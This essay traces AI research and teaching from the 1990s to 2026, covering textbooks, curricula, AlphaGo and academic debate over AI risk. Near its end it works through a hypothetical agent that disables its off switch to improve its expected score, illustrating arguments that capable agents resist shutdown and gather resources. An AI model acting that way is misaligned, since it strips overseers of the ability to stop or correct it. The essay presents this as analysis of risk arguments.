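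Papers also make researchers easier for companies to find. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared researchers who had papers accepted by a leading AI conference with similar researchers who had papers rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of a move to a top company by two to six percentage points over the next one to three years. They estimate that such moves reduce the number of public AI papers by about 1,000 a year. That is under half a percent of the 258,000 published in 2024, but the missing papers would have come from researchers good enough for top companies to hire.

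### What outsiders cannot see

Companies now withhold some of what those papers would have contained. In 2020, about half of notable models came with their training code. Of the 95 that Stanford HAI counted in 2025, 80 came without it and four came with code that anyone could freely use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how many weights their largest models have, how much data they trained on or how long training took. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on such disclosures, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's review of the Stanford figures.

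Outsiders also see models late. OpenAI's chart of pretraining loss included an unreleased internal model. Mowshowitz notes a further gap between that model and GPT-6.2, which was already a large step up from GPT-5.2. An academic who tests the best public system and reports what it cannot do may be describing a limit that a company has already passed.

Failed training runs are perhaps the hardest thing for outsiders to learn about. Koch and Peterson write that getting a large network to train takes intuition, unwritten know-how and sometimes thousands of false starts, and a published paper usually describes the run that worked. If gw is right about OpenAI's two bad years, an outsider in 2025 could see that the company's new models were not much better at prediction, but had no good way to tell whether the method had reached its limit or OpenAI had made mistakes. Those two explanations lead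 to opposite forecasts. An employee who had watched the runs fail might have known which explanation was right.

Employees don't see everything either. Before November 2026, an engineer at Anthropic had no published record of OpenAI's losses to compare with Anthropic's, and Kaplan says laboratories rarely share this kind of data. Much of what insiders know also concerns one company's methods over the next few months, and it goes out of date quickly.

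Universities still do most of the published AI research. They produced more of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 than any other sector, while companies' contribution fell from 19 papers in 2022 to six in 2024. Secrecy probably explains part of that fall, since nobody can cite unpublished results. Universities also train nearly all the people the companies hire, and they can work on questions that aren't tied to a product.

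Universities and hospitals are also well placed to check companies' systems in use. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026), an opinion article, argues that they know which questions matter in a laboratory or on a ward, and can test whether a model works outside the place where its makers developed it. But they often lack the computing power. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of academic computer science, announced a centre to coordinate shared access to chips, data and models.

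Good work doesn't always need the largest machines. OLMo 3.1 Think, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer weights than Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, but Stanford HAI reports that the two models do about equally well on several benchmarks. The institute achieved this by carefully choosing and cleaning its training data.

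## 1995 to 2026: the standard textbook and course set against the methods that worked

Most people who took a general AI course after the mid-1990s probably used the same textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Russell is a professor at Berkeley, and Norvig later became the Google research director who answered Chomsky. The first edition came out in 1995, and Haigh writes in *Communications of the ACM* that the book quickly became the standard undergraduate text around the world. Its publisher, Pearson, says that more than 1,500 universities use it. Its four editions are a fairly good record of what lecturers thought an AI student should know while neural networks were taking over the industry.

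### The rational agent

AI textbooks of the 1980s mostly described one specialised program after another. Russell and Norvig wanted a single framework, and in the preface to their third edition they apologise to anyone whose subfield has become harder to recognise as a result. There Russell and Norvig define AI as the study of agents, meaning anything that receives information from its surroundings and acts on them. Even a thermostat counts, though only just. A rational agent picks the action with the best expected result:

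$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_s P(s\mid a,e)\,U(s)$$

Here $e$ is what the agent has perceived so far, $s$ is a possible outcome, and $U(s)$ is how good that outcome would be.

Every edition includes a puzzle called the wumpus world, in which an agent explores a dark cave laid out as a grid. Some squares contain pits, and the agent feels a breeze in any square next to one. Suppose it starts in a corner, visits the two neighbouring squares, and feels a breeze in both. Three unexplored squares border the ones it has visited. Square A touches only the first breezy square, C touches only the second, and B touches both. The agent can deduce that A or B contains a pit, and that B or C does. But it can't prove that any of the three is safe, so this doesn't help it choose.

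Suppose that each unexplored square has a pit with probability 0.2. A pit in B, which has probability 0.2, would explain both breezes whatever is in A and C. If B has no pit, then A and C must both have one, and the probability of this combination is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032. So the probability of a pit in B is 0.2/0.232, or 0.86. For A and C it is (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.032)/0.232, or 0.31 each, so the agent should avoid B.

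This framework can include neural networks, since a network can supply the probabilities or choose the action directly. But Russell and Norvig expected learning to work alongside explicit knowledge. They wrote in the preface that the role of learning constrains agent design, "favoring explicit knowledge representation and reasoning". The most successful learning systems of the next decade contained hardly any explicit knowledge.

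### Four tables of contents

Chapter counts are a crude measure of a book, but they show the trend. The figures below come from the contents pages of the first three editions of Russell and Norvig's textbook and the international version of the fourth, which has slightly more chapters than the American one.

| | 1995 | 2003 | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and games | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
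| Logic and knowledge | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Planning | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability and decisions | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Learning | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Language, vision and robots | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Introduction, philosophy, outlook | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **All chapters** | 27 | 27 | 27 | 29 |
| Pages mainly on neural networks | 25 | 13 | 10 | 64 |
| Share of the main text | 3% | 1% | 1% | 6% |

Haigh counts one of the 27 chapters in the 1995 edition as about neural networks, which is slightly generous because that chapter also covered learning in Bayesian networks. In 2003 Russell and Norvig cut neural networks to a section of a chapter on statistical learning, and in 2009 they shortened that section. Over the four editions, logic and knowledge fell from 22% of the pages to 13%. Probability gained much of that space, as one might expect in a field that had accepted Pearl's ideas.

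The cut was defensible in 2003, when machine learning conferences were also rejecting neural network papers. It looks much worse in the third edition, which was current until Russell and Norvig's fourth appeared in April 2020. AlexNet and the transformer both came out between the two editions. A student who bought the standard textbook in 2019 got ten pages on neural networks and nine on inductive logic programming, a way of learning logical rules from examples. Even the cover looked dated, with pictures of Aristotle, Thomas Bayes, the robot Shakey and Charles Rosen, whose group had built Shakey after giving up on its neural network machine in the 1960s.

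For the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig added one chapter on deep learning and another on deep learning for language. They brought in specialists, including Ian Goodfellow, the lead author of a standard textbook on deep learning, and Jacob Devlin, who had led the work on Google's language model BERT. The book covers the transformer in about three pages. The timing was unlucky, since OpenAI published GPT-3 about a month after the edition came out.

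These counts are a poor guide to Russell and Norvig's own opinions. Norvig co-wrote *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, which advises trusting large data sets over elaborate models, in the same year that the third edition came out. A textbook for over a thousand universities has to suit lecturers who have already prepared their courses. Russell and Norvig estimated that about 80% of the third edition reflected older work, though they had rewritten most of that material.

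### What students have to take

ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the AAAI jointly publish recommendations for computer science degrees and revise them about once a decade. Universities use them worldwide, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*. The latest version has a core that "every computer science graduate must know" (ACM 2024). In the section on AI, ACM's *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI core takes up 12 hours, compared with nine for AI and robotics in 1991. A few more hours of relevant teaching count towards algorithms or mathematics.

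| | Hours for every student | Extra hours for depth |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 5 (3 counted under algorithms) | 6 |
| Machine learning | 4 | 6 |
| Applications and effects on society | 3 | 3 |
| General issues | 2 | 1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 2 (1 counted under mathematics) | 2 |

Students learn search in more depth than machine learning, though the two look about equal here. The committee expects students to choose a search method for a problem and program it. Neural networks share the four hours of machine learning with eight other topics, and students learn how training works "without details of the calculations". Even in the extra hours, the committee wanted the basic kinds of deep network taught by intuition, with no mathematics, so a graduate could meet all of these requirements without working through backpropagation.

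The committee said that it had slightly reduced its coverage of symbolic methods. It kept the rest because they have unique capabilities, are used in practice, contribute to a broad education, and are combined with learning in newer systems. Large language models came into wide use after the first draft, so the committee had to add them before it finished.

Degrees in AI itself often go only a little further. Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, analysed the requirements of 66 American AI majors in April 2026. Of these, 92% required a course in general AI and 77% required one in machine learning, but only slightly more than a third required one in deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI systems. Students can often take deep learning as an elective, and courses in general AI or machine learning may well include some neural networks.

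Course lists also make teaching look more modern than it is. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) compares two versions of an introductory course at the University of Washington Bothell. In 2023 students did a series of Berkeley projects, built around the video game Pac-Man, on search, games, reinforcement learning and language. For 2026 Pisan kept the classical projects and set aside weeks five to eight for building a language model from scratch. Students had to use AI tools in the course, and Pisan thought they should understand how those tools worked. But class time ran short, and Pisan used it for team projects and made the language model optional reading.

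Both syllabuses list Russell and Norvig, but Pisan says that neither version of the course was really based on the book. So a textbook's contents may be a poor guide to what any particular class learned. Pisan, who finished a doctorate in symbolic AI in 1998, admits to having been slow to accept language models as more than "fluent pattern-matching".

### What training a language model takes

The next table compares the main parts of the job with the contents of the international fourth edition.

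| What the work requires | Where the textbook covers it |
|---|---|
| Probability, and predicting the next word | Chapters 12 and 24 |
| Backpropagation and other training methods | Chapter 22 |
| The transformer and pretraining | Chapter 25, about seven pages |
| Reinforcement learning | Chapters 16 and 23 |
| Testing on data the model has not seen | Chapter 19 |
| Collecting and cleaning trillions of words | General advice in Chapter 19 |
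| Choosing the model's size with scaling laws | No section |
| Splitting one model across thousands of chips | No section |
| Rescuing a training run that goes wrong | No section |

On a generous count, seven of the textbook's 29 chapters, about a quarter of its pages, bear directly on the work. Those chapters cover the ideas reasonably well. The missing parts are mostly engineering, and they determine whether a training run succeeds.

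A model the size of DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion weights. Common training methods store about 16 bytes per weight, because they keep running averages of past adjustments as well as the weight itself. That is 1,120 gigabytes, so a team would need 14 chips with 80 gigabytes each just to hold the model during training. Training on 1.4 trillion pieces of text takes about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion calculations, or $5.9\times10^{23}$. A chip that does $4\times10^{14}$ calculations a second would need 47 years. A thousand chips could do it in 17 days if they never broke down or waited for each other. In practice both happen, and much of the skill in training large models lies in dealing with these failures and delays.

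A student could know every chapter of Russell and Norvig and still be unable to run this. Most people with a doctorate in machine learning couldn't run it either, so this is only a mild criticism of an introductory textbook. But the gap matters when someone cites a background in AI as a reason to trust their view of what these systems will do next.

### Why courses change slowly

Some of the delay is administrative. Muzny and colleagues say a new degree can take one to two years to get through university approval. In *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026), a lecturer complains that a new curriculum is often out of date by the time the authorities approve it. Another participant says AI teaching still revolves around projects like chess bots.

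Prerequisites also delay the teaching of AI. The *CRA Summit Report on AI Undergraduate and Graduate Education and Research* (Tadimalla, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of American universities for the Computing Research Association, which represents computing departments and laboratories. Across the 113 schools analysed so far, students needed 4.4 semesters on average before they could take a first AI course, and at some schools they had to wait until the end of their final year. Mathematics requirements accounted for much of the delay. Lecturers couldn't assume that students had studied any AI before, so several courses at the same university would each teach the same basics, which leaves less time for new material.

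Lecturers teach what they know and reuse projects that work, and projects on search algorithms run on any laptop. Companies have also been hiring away many of the people best able to teach other methods.

Universities can move faster when students demand it. Muzny and colleagues found 62 AI majors in January 2026 and 73 in April, though a new degree can consist largely of old courses.

### Where people learned deep learning

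Universities did teach deep learning, but usually outside the general AI course. Haigh recalls that the neural network specialists at Manchester in the 1990s had backgrounds in electrical engineering and physics. *Comparative Analysis Vision of Worldwide AI Courses* (2024) finds separate courses on machine learning and deep learning in AI degrees around the world. A Stanford course on deep learning for images began in 2015 with about 150 students and had 750 two years later. A student there could learn the wumpus world in one course and convolutional networks in another, so you learn little from hearing that someone "studied AI at Stanford".

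Much of the teaching was available to people outside universities. Goodfellow, Bengio and Aaron Courville put their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) online for free. Researchers posted papers before journals had reviewed them, often with working code. In 2012 Hinton introduced RMSprop, a method for adjusting the size of training steps, on a slide in his free online course. He never published the method in a paper, so thousands of papers cite the lecture instead.

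The remaining knowledge passed from person to person. Krizhevsky and Sutskever learned from Hinton, and people now learn large-scale training mainly inside the companies that do it. Tadimalla and colleagues report that university leaders who met in July 2025, five years after GPT-3, were still discussing the need for graduate courses on training large models.

### AlphaGo and the case for search

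The comparison so far has been unfavorable to the textbook. The best argument in its defense is that some of the most impressive neural systems depend on methods from its older chapters.

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Go offers about 250 moves at each turn, so looking four moves ahead means nearly four billion sequences. AlphaGo used neural networks to decide which sequences were worth examining, and a method called Monte Carlo tree search to examine them. In AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version, the program examines next whichever move $a$ has the highest value of

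$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average result so far of lines that begin with move $a$, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. $P(a)$ is the probability that the network gave the move before the search. $N(a)$ is the number of times the program has tried the move, $N$ is the number of tries for all moves, and $c$ is a constant.

Suppose that $c$ is 1 and the program has made 100 tries. The network gave move A a probability of 0.6, and 80 tries of A averaged 0.50. It gave move B a probability of only 0.1, but 20 tries of B averaged 0.55. A now scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.574, and B scores 0.55 + 0.1 × 10/21 = 0.598, so the program tries B again. An untried move to which the network gave 0.001 scores just 0.01, and the program will probably never try it. The program can therefore use search results to correct the network's initial probabilities, while using those probabilities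 to avoid wasting tries on hopeless moves.

DeepMind measured how much each part contributed, in its 2016 paper on AlphaGo and in a 2017 paper, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. The ratings use the Elo scale, as in chess:

| | Rating |
|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, a leading earlier program with tree search but no deep network | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
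| AlphaGo Zero's network with search | 5,185 |

Taken literally, the gap between the last two figures means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Search also contributed to the 3,055, because the network had learned by imitating the moves its own searches selected.

This is strong evidence for search, one of the two general ideas that AI students learned in the 1980s, but not for the other, hand-written knowledge. AlphaGo Zero played better than the first AlphaGo without learning from human games, as its predecessor had. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, still searched a tree, but it used a model of the game that it had learned instead of the game's rules. Sutton would have predicted both results, since search and learning were the two methods he recommended.

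### Decision processes

Reinforcement learning owes a similar debt to the textbook. Its usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process, which Russell and Norvig have taught since 1995. An agent in state $s$ takes action $a$, receives a reward $R$, and moves to a new state $s'$ with some probability. The value of a state is then

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

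where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the reward might be 1 for a correct final answer.

The textbook's main way of solving this equation is to calculate the value of every state repeatedly until the numbers settle. That is impossible for text, because with 50,000 possible pieces there are about $10^{47}$ different texts only ten pieces long. Companies instead adjust the network directly. For example, a model might try a problem eight times and succeed twice. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt did 0.75 better than average and each wrong one 0.25 worse. Training then makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely.

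Russell and Norvig also cover this approach, under the name "policy search", in about two pages. A student who understood those pages in 2020 would have had a head start on what companies did four years later.

### The Riemann proof

Lean is closer to symbolic AI as its founders imagined it. It is a formal language for mathematics, with a small program that checks whether each step of a proof follows by fixed rules. The checker doesn't estimate probabilities or learn from data.

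In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take almost two years to read at 50 lines a minute, eight hours a day. Lean's community certified it the day after its release, following several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed it with further computer checks, which he reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

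A defender of symbolic AI can fairly point out that nobody would have had reason to trust those 17 million lines without a logical checker. Language models make convincing mistakes, and one wrong step makes a long proof fail. In this case the most advanced neural system needed the kind of logical checking that critics had long said neural networks lacked.

But Lean didn't find the proof. Symbolic researchers had hoped that programs could discover theorems by searching through logical steps, and Russell and Norvig have described such programs since their first edition. In decades of use, those programs got nowhere near proving the Riemann hypothesis. Lean had existed since 2013, and the change by 2026 was the neural model.

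The reply seems mostly right, but it separates finding proofs from checking them too sharply. A model that can run Lean can test each step immediately and drop a bad idea before building on it. Developers can also reward a model in training for proofs that pass, much as AlphaGo Zero's network was trained to imitate the results of its searches. Models could learn Lean only because mathematicians and logicians had spent years writing proofs in it by hand.

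These hybrids support the modest claim that the symbolic methods of exact search and exact checking make learned systems much stronger, but not the older, bolder claim that intelligence would come from knowledge people wrote down. Researchers who said in 2010 that neural networks would need help with strict reasoning have a fairly good record, unless they also concluded that the networks would never do serious mathematics.

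### Teaching a whole field

A general textbook doesn't have to follow the latest benchmark results. A book that taught only the most successful method of 1985 would have taught expert systems, and its readers would soon have had to learn something else. Search and logic are still the right tools for planning a delivery route or checking the design of a chip. Students who have seen several methods are also better able to notice when the current one is failing.

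This justifies keeping the chapters on logic, but not giving neural networks only ten pages throughout the 2010s, when a broad survey should have given them at least a chapter. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), researchers in knowledge representation, a symbolic field, complain that standard textbooks are out of date on their subject too, and that most courses teach it with small theoretical examples. Loyalty to the old methods can't explain that. General textbooks are slow to change, and they took longest to catch up on the parts of the field that were changing most quickly.

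The space that Russell and Norvig gave to neural networks is also a poor measure of how seriously they took the consequences of AI. They closed the 1995 edition with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which was at most three pages long. Russell later became one of the best-known academics to warn about what could happen if AI does succeed.

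## 2008 to 2017: what senior academics said about AI risk

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the AAAI, set up a panel to consider AI's long-term future. Its remit, which is still on the AAAI's website, included the possibility that machines would surpass human intelligence and people would lose control of them. Senior academics returned to the subject several times over the next nine years, and most of those who spoke up thought the danger was remote.

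### The AAAI panel

Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the panel. Its 25 members included Tom Mitchell, who wrote a widely used textbook on machine learning, and Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team behind a prize-winning self-driving car. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun were not on the panel. The member closest to deep learning was probably Andrew Ng of Stanford, whose group published the 2009 work on training networks with graphics cards.

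After several months of emails and calls, 19 members of the AAAI panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California. The chairs had in mind the 1975 meeting there, where biologists discussed the risks of genetic engineering. But Horvitz and Selman (2009) called the two situations very different in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The biologists had suddenly gained the power to alter genes and had recently halted some of their own research, while AI researchers openly described their field's progress as somewhat disappointing.

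One group, under David McAllester, considered the "intelligence explosion". The statistician I. J. Good had proposed in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which could do the same in turn. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems", but it wanted more research on how to check what complex programs might do. Some members also wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could study how likely one was. The group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

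This is weaker evidence of expert opinion than it looks. The interim report gives no probabilities or count of who agreed, and it barely explains the scepticism. It also doesn't mention that McAllester, who chaired the group on loss of control, was apparently much more worried than the panel's summary suggests. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 blog post, cites a newspaper article in which he said machines would inevitably design better versions of themselves and called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario". He also thought it could happen within a couple of decades.

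The panel did better on nearer dangers. Another group warned that criminals and hostile governments might build malware that learns, though the chairs knew of no cases yet. Sixteen years later, a new panel with seven of the same members listed AI-driven cybercrime among the threats that need immediate attention (AAAI, 2025).

### Bostrom in Phoenix

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a machine far more capable than people could be disastrous if its goals differed from ours, and that work on the problem should start well in advance. In February 2016 he spoke at the AAAI's annual conference in Phoenix. In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2016) called him the conference's most controversial speaker in recent memory. Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave him credibility he didn't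 deserve.

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist then at Duke University, described the reaction in the room. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had been on the 2009 panel, got a laugh by pointing out that the talk contained no data, though he granted that this was inherent in the subject. Thomas Dietterich, the AAAI's president and also a member of the 2009 panel, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea. Moshe Vardi of Rice University said it was as if everyone had responded to the discovery of DNA's structure by listing ways to abuse it.

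Conitzer thought Vardi was right that some current fears would prove unfounded, but added that there must also be risks nobody had thought of yet. The comparison with DNA also leaves out the Asilomar conference, where biologists addressed the dangers 22 years after the discovery. By then they could already alter genes and had to pause their work to catch up. Vardi's advice is safe only if AI researchers would get a similar chance to pause.

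Conitzer blamed the field's reluctance to discuss superintelligence on its history. Early researchers had promised far too much, and AI lost money and respect when the results disappointed. Haigh doubts that the first AI winter happened, but researchers remembered it as if it had. Those who stayed learned to avoid anything that looked like hype, and many people in machine learning stopped calling their work AI. Researchers took up narrower problems, such as scheduling observations for the Hubble Space Telescope. They had also seen programs master chess with methods that were useless for most other problems, so a new success didn't convince them that the hard part was over.

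Conitzer and Stuart Russell gave a similar account in the AAAI's 2025 report, writing that the field "learned to be careful and avoid speculating about the future" and that philosophers such as Bostrom took over the speculating.

This explanation is believable, but researchers applied their caution unevenly. They told the public that loss of control was unlikely, which is also a forecast. Researchers who refused to speculate would have said they didn't know. Conitzer came close to saying this in 2016, when he pointed out that most AI researchers had dismissed the work that led to deep learning until it produced impressive results, so even their short-term predictions could be far off. The end of the century was then 84 years away, and 84 years earlier Alan Turing had not yet published his 1936 paper on the theory of computing.

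### Etzioni's poll

In March 2016, a few weeks after Etzioni complained about the lack of data, the AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows. The AAAI gives that title to researchers with a long record of important work. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

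| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in an article whose headline said that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and by that measure 92.5% of the fellows agreed with him.

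Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Technology Review). They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anybody about a threat. Russell had taken the survey himself and answered "more than 25 years", but he was still worried. Bostrom's book explicitly did not depend on a breakthrough being close. Three-quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence eventually, and the headline could equally have reported that. By Etzioni's logic, they wrote, people should also ignore the worst risks of climate change, which are decades away too.

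Their main point is easy to put in numbers. The chance of a catastrophe from superintelligence is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{catastrophe})=P(\text{superintelligence})\times P(\text{catastrophe}\mid\text{superintelligence})$$

Suppose two fellows both think superintelligence has a 75% chance of arriving eventually, but not within 25 years. One thinks it would have a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the other thinks 0.1%. Their overall estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 7.5% and 0.075%, a hundredfold difference, but they would have given Etzioni the same answer.

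Dafoe and Russell cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, who had written to 100 of the most cited AI researchers. Of the 29 who replied, more than half gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. This was weak evidence, because so few had replied and many bad outcomes fall short of extinction.

In a response that November, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he still held that scientists should judge claims about risk by data. He didn't answer the objection that his data were about when superintelligence would arrive, not about risk.

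Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, quotes Etzioni as saying that malevolent AI is reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years. He denied only that it was urgent, which is a better argument than the one in his headline, and a poll about dates is relevant to it. People who work on safety a century too early may prepare for the wrong kind of machine. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, gives the usual answer that making such machines safe could take even longer than building them. In 2016 nobody had a good estimate of how long either would take.

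Etzioni's views on timing depended on his views about methods. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he said AlphaGo had learned from 30 million positions, and that intelligence involved much more than problems with that much training data. His institute had offered a $50,000 prize for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science exam. None of the 8,000 teams scored above 60%. These scores were good evidence of what programs could do in 2016, but developers then found that ordinary text could serve as training data for almost any subject. In 2019 a program from Etzioni's institute scored over 90% on questions of this type.

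He also argued that the pessimists were confusing intelligence with autonomy, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). The two are different, since a program can answer questions very well without doing anything on its own. But the distinction is reassuring only if people choose not to build autonomous systems, and the AAAI's 2025 report describes an explosion of start-ups hoping to sell AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for their users.

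To his credit, Etzioni later named the events that would make him worry. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists them: programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and success on limited versions of the Turing test. Language models have since passed limited Turing tests, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers. Etzioni expected ample time to prepare once such signs appeared. This is the weakest part of his case, because he had no data for it either.

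### Bundy's argument

In February 2017, Communications of the ACM printed a fuller argument, *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, by Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh, an expert on getting computers to reason. Bundy (2017) rejected the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which machines are approaching human level and will then pass it. He wrote that there are many kinds of intelligence, and that AI systems are very good at narrow tasks and useless at others. Neither the chess computer Deep Blue nor the self-driving car Boss could do the other's task. A general machine would need common sense, an area where many problems remained unsolved after decades of work. Bundy didn't rule out such a machine, but he had lived through too many cycles of hype to expect one soon.

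He thought the real danger came from machines that were too dumb. People see a program beat everyone at Go, assume it is clever in other ways, and trust it with things it can't do. A medical program might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease outside its knowledge. Mistakes like this would hurt individuals but not threaten humanity.

Bundy made an exception for weapons. Ronald Reagan's 1983 plan for missile defence would have required computers to fire at Soviet missiles within seconds, with no time for a person to check. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a rising moon and a flock of geese for an attack. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the new system would most likely start a nuclear war by accident.

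Bundy's warning about misplaced trust has held up well, because language models still make confident mistakes. His claim about narrowness has not held up, since Claude, the model behind the Riemann proof, also writes software and can discuss a patient's symptoms. Bundy had considered a general system made of many narrow programs with a switch to choose between them, and rightly thought it inadequate, but he did not expect a single network to learn so many tasks.

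Signs of what Bundy missed were already visible. In May 2016, a month before the date on Bundy's manuscript, Conitzer wrote that something was different this time. Researchers used to work on Atari games, speech and images with separate methods, but the same techniques lay behind recent progress on all three, and AlphaGo used them too. Myriam Abramson objected in a letter to Communications of the ACM that Bundy's four examples left out most of what deep learning had done. Bundy replied that general intelligence "still looks distant" and that Abramson was extrapolating from narrow successes.

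Even if Bundy had been right about the machines, his conclusion wouldn't follow. His own exception shows that a stupid machine can threaten humanity if people give it enough power, and people tend to give more power to machines that work well. A machine also doesn't need to surpass people in every kind of intelligence. One that was hopeless at cooking or comforting a child could still be very dangerous if it was better than anyone at planning and breaking into computers.

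### Deep learning researchers were dismissive too

Bundy, who came from the symbolic tradition, seems to have underrated the risk because he underrated neural networks, but many people who believed in neural networks dismissed the risk too. David Krueger, who joined the field because he saw deep learning taking off, recalls that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all played down the danger in those years. Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Bengio soon came to think that a few people should probably work on it, but that other problems were more pressing. (He and Hinton became much more worried later.) By about 2016, Krueger found that other researchers no longer mocked him for working on AI safety. When he told them at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they said that was cool and talked about their own research.

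Russell had been speaking publicly about the danger since 2013, but the deep learning researchers around Krueger dismissed him as a believer in old-fashioned AI. People now use a background in that same academic tradition as a reason to ignore someone's reassurance about the risk.

Some machine learning specialists were worried. Slate Star Codex's list includes Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network pioneer who called Russell's concerns reasonable, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. It also includes Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton told a conference that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries".

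Neither source can show how common each view was, because Krueger is one person remembering events from years ago and the blog post lists only researchers who had expressed such views. But they do show that in 2015, knowing a lot about neural networks did not reliably make people worry about AI or stop them from worrying.

### The record of the people who warned

If failing to foresee deep learning counts against the academics who dismissed AI risk, it should also count against the people who warned about that risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the problem long before most academics took it seriously. For years he was very sceptical of neural networks. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Collier credits him with admitting that this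 was a mistake. But Collier complains that the book, though it is about deep learning, reaches the same conclusions Yudkowsky held before deep learning.

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro reasoned mostly about an abstract agent, much like the rational agent in Russell and Norvig's textbook. They asked what such an agent would do if its designers got its goal slightly wrong.

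Suppose an agent scores 1 if it finishes a task and 0 if it doesn't. There is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off first, and otherwise it succeeds 99% of the time. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. Disabling the switch would remove that danger but take some time, lowering its chance of success to 98% and making its expected score 0.98. The agent therefore disables the switch, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Omohundro argued that, for similar reasons, almost any goal would lead a capable agent to protect itself and gather resources.

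The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to an agent that pursues a fixed goal consistently and knows about the switch. Companies train a language model to predict text and then to give answers that score well, without writing in a fixed goal, and researchers still disagree about how closely the result resembles such an agent. Language models also learned to follow instructions in ordinary English. Conitzer and Russell note that, five years before the AAAI report, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system by telling it to answer like Martin Luther King or Gandhi. The early risk theorists hadn't planned for such a system either. Conitzer and Russell also warn that methods like this tend to be extremely brittle.

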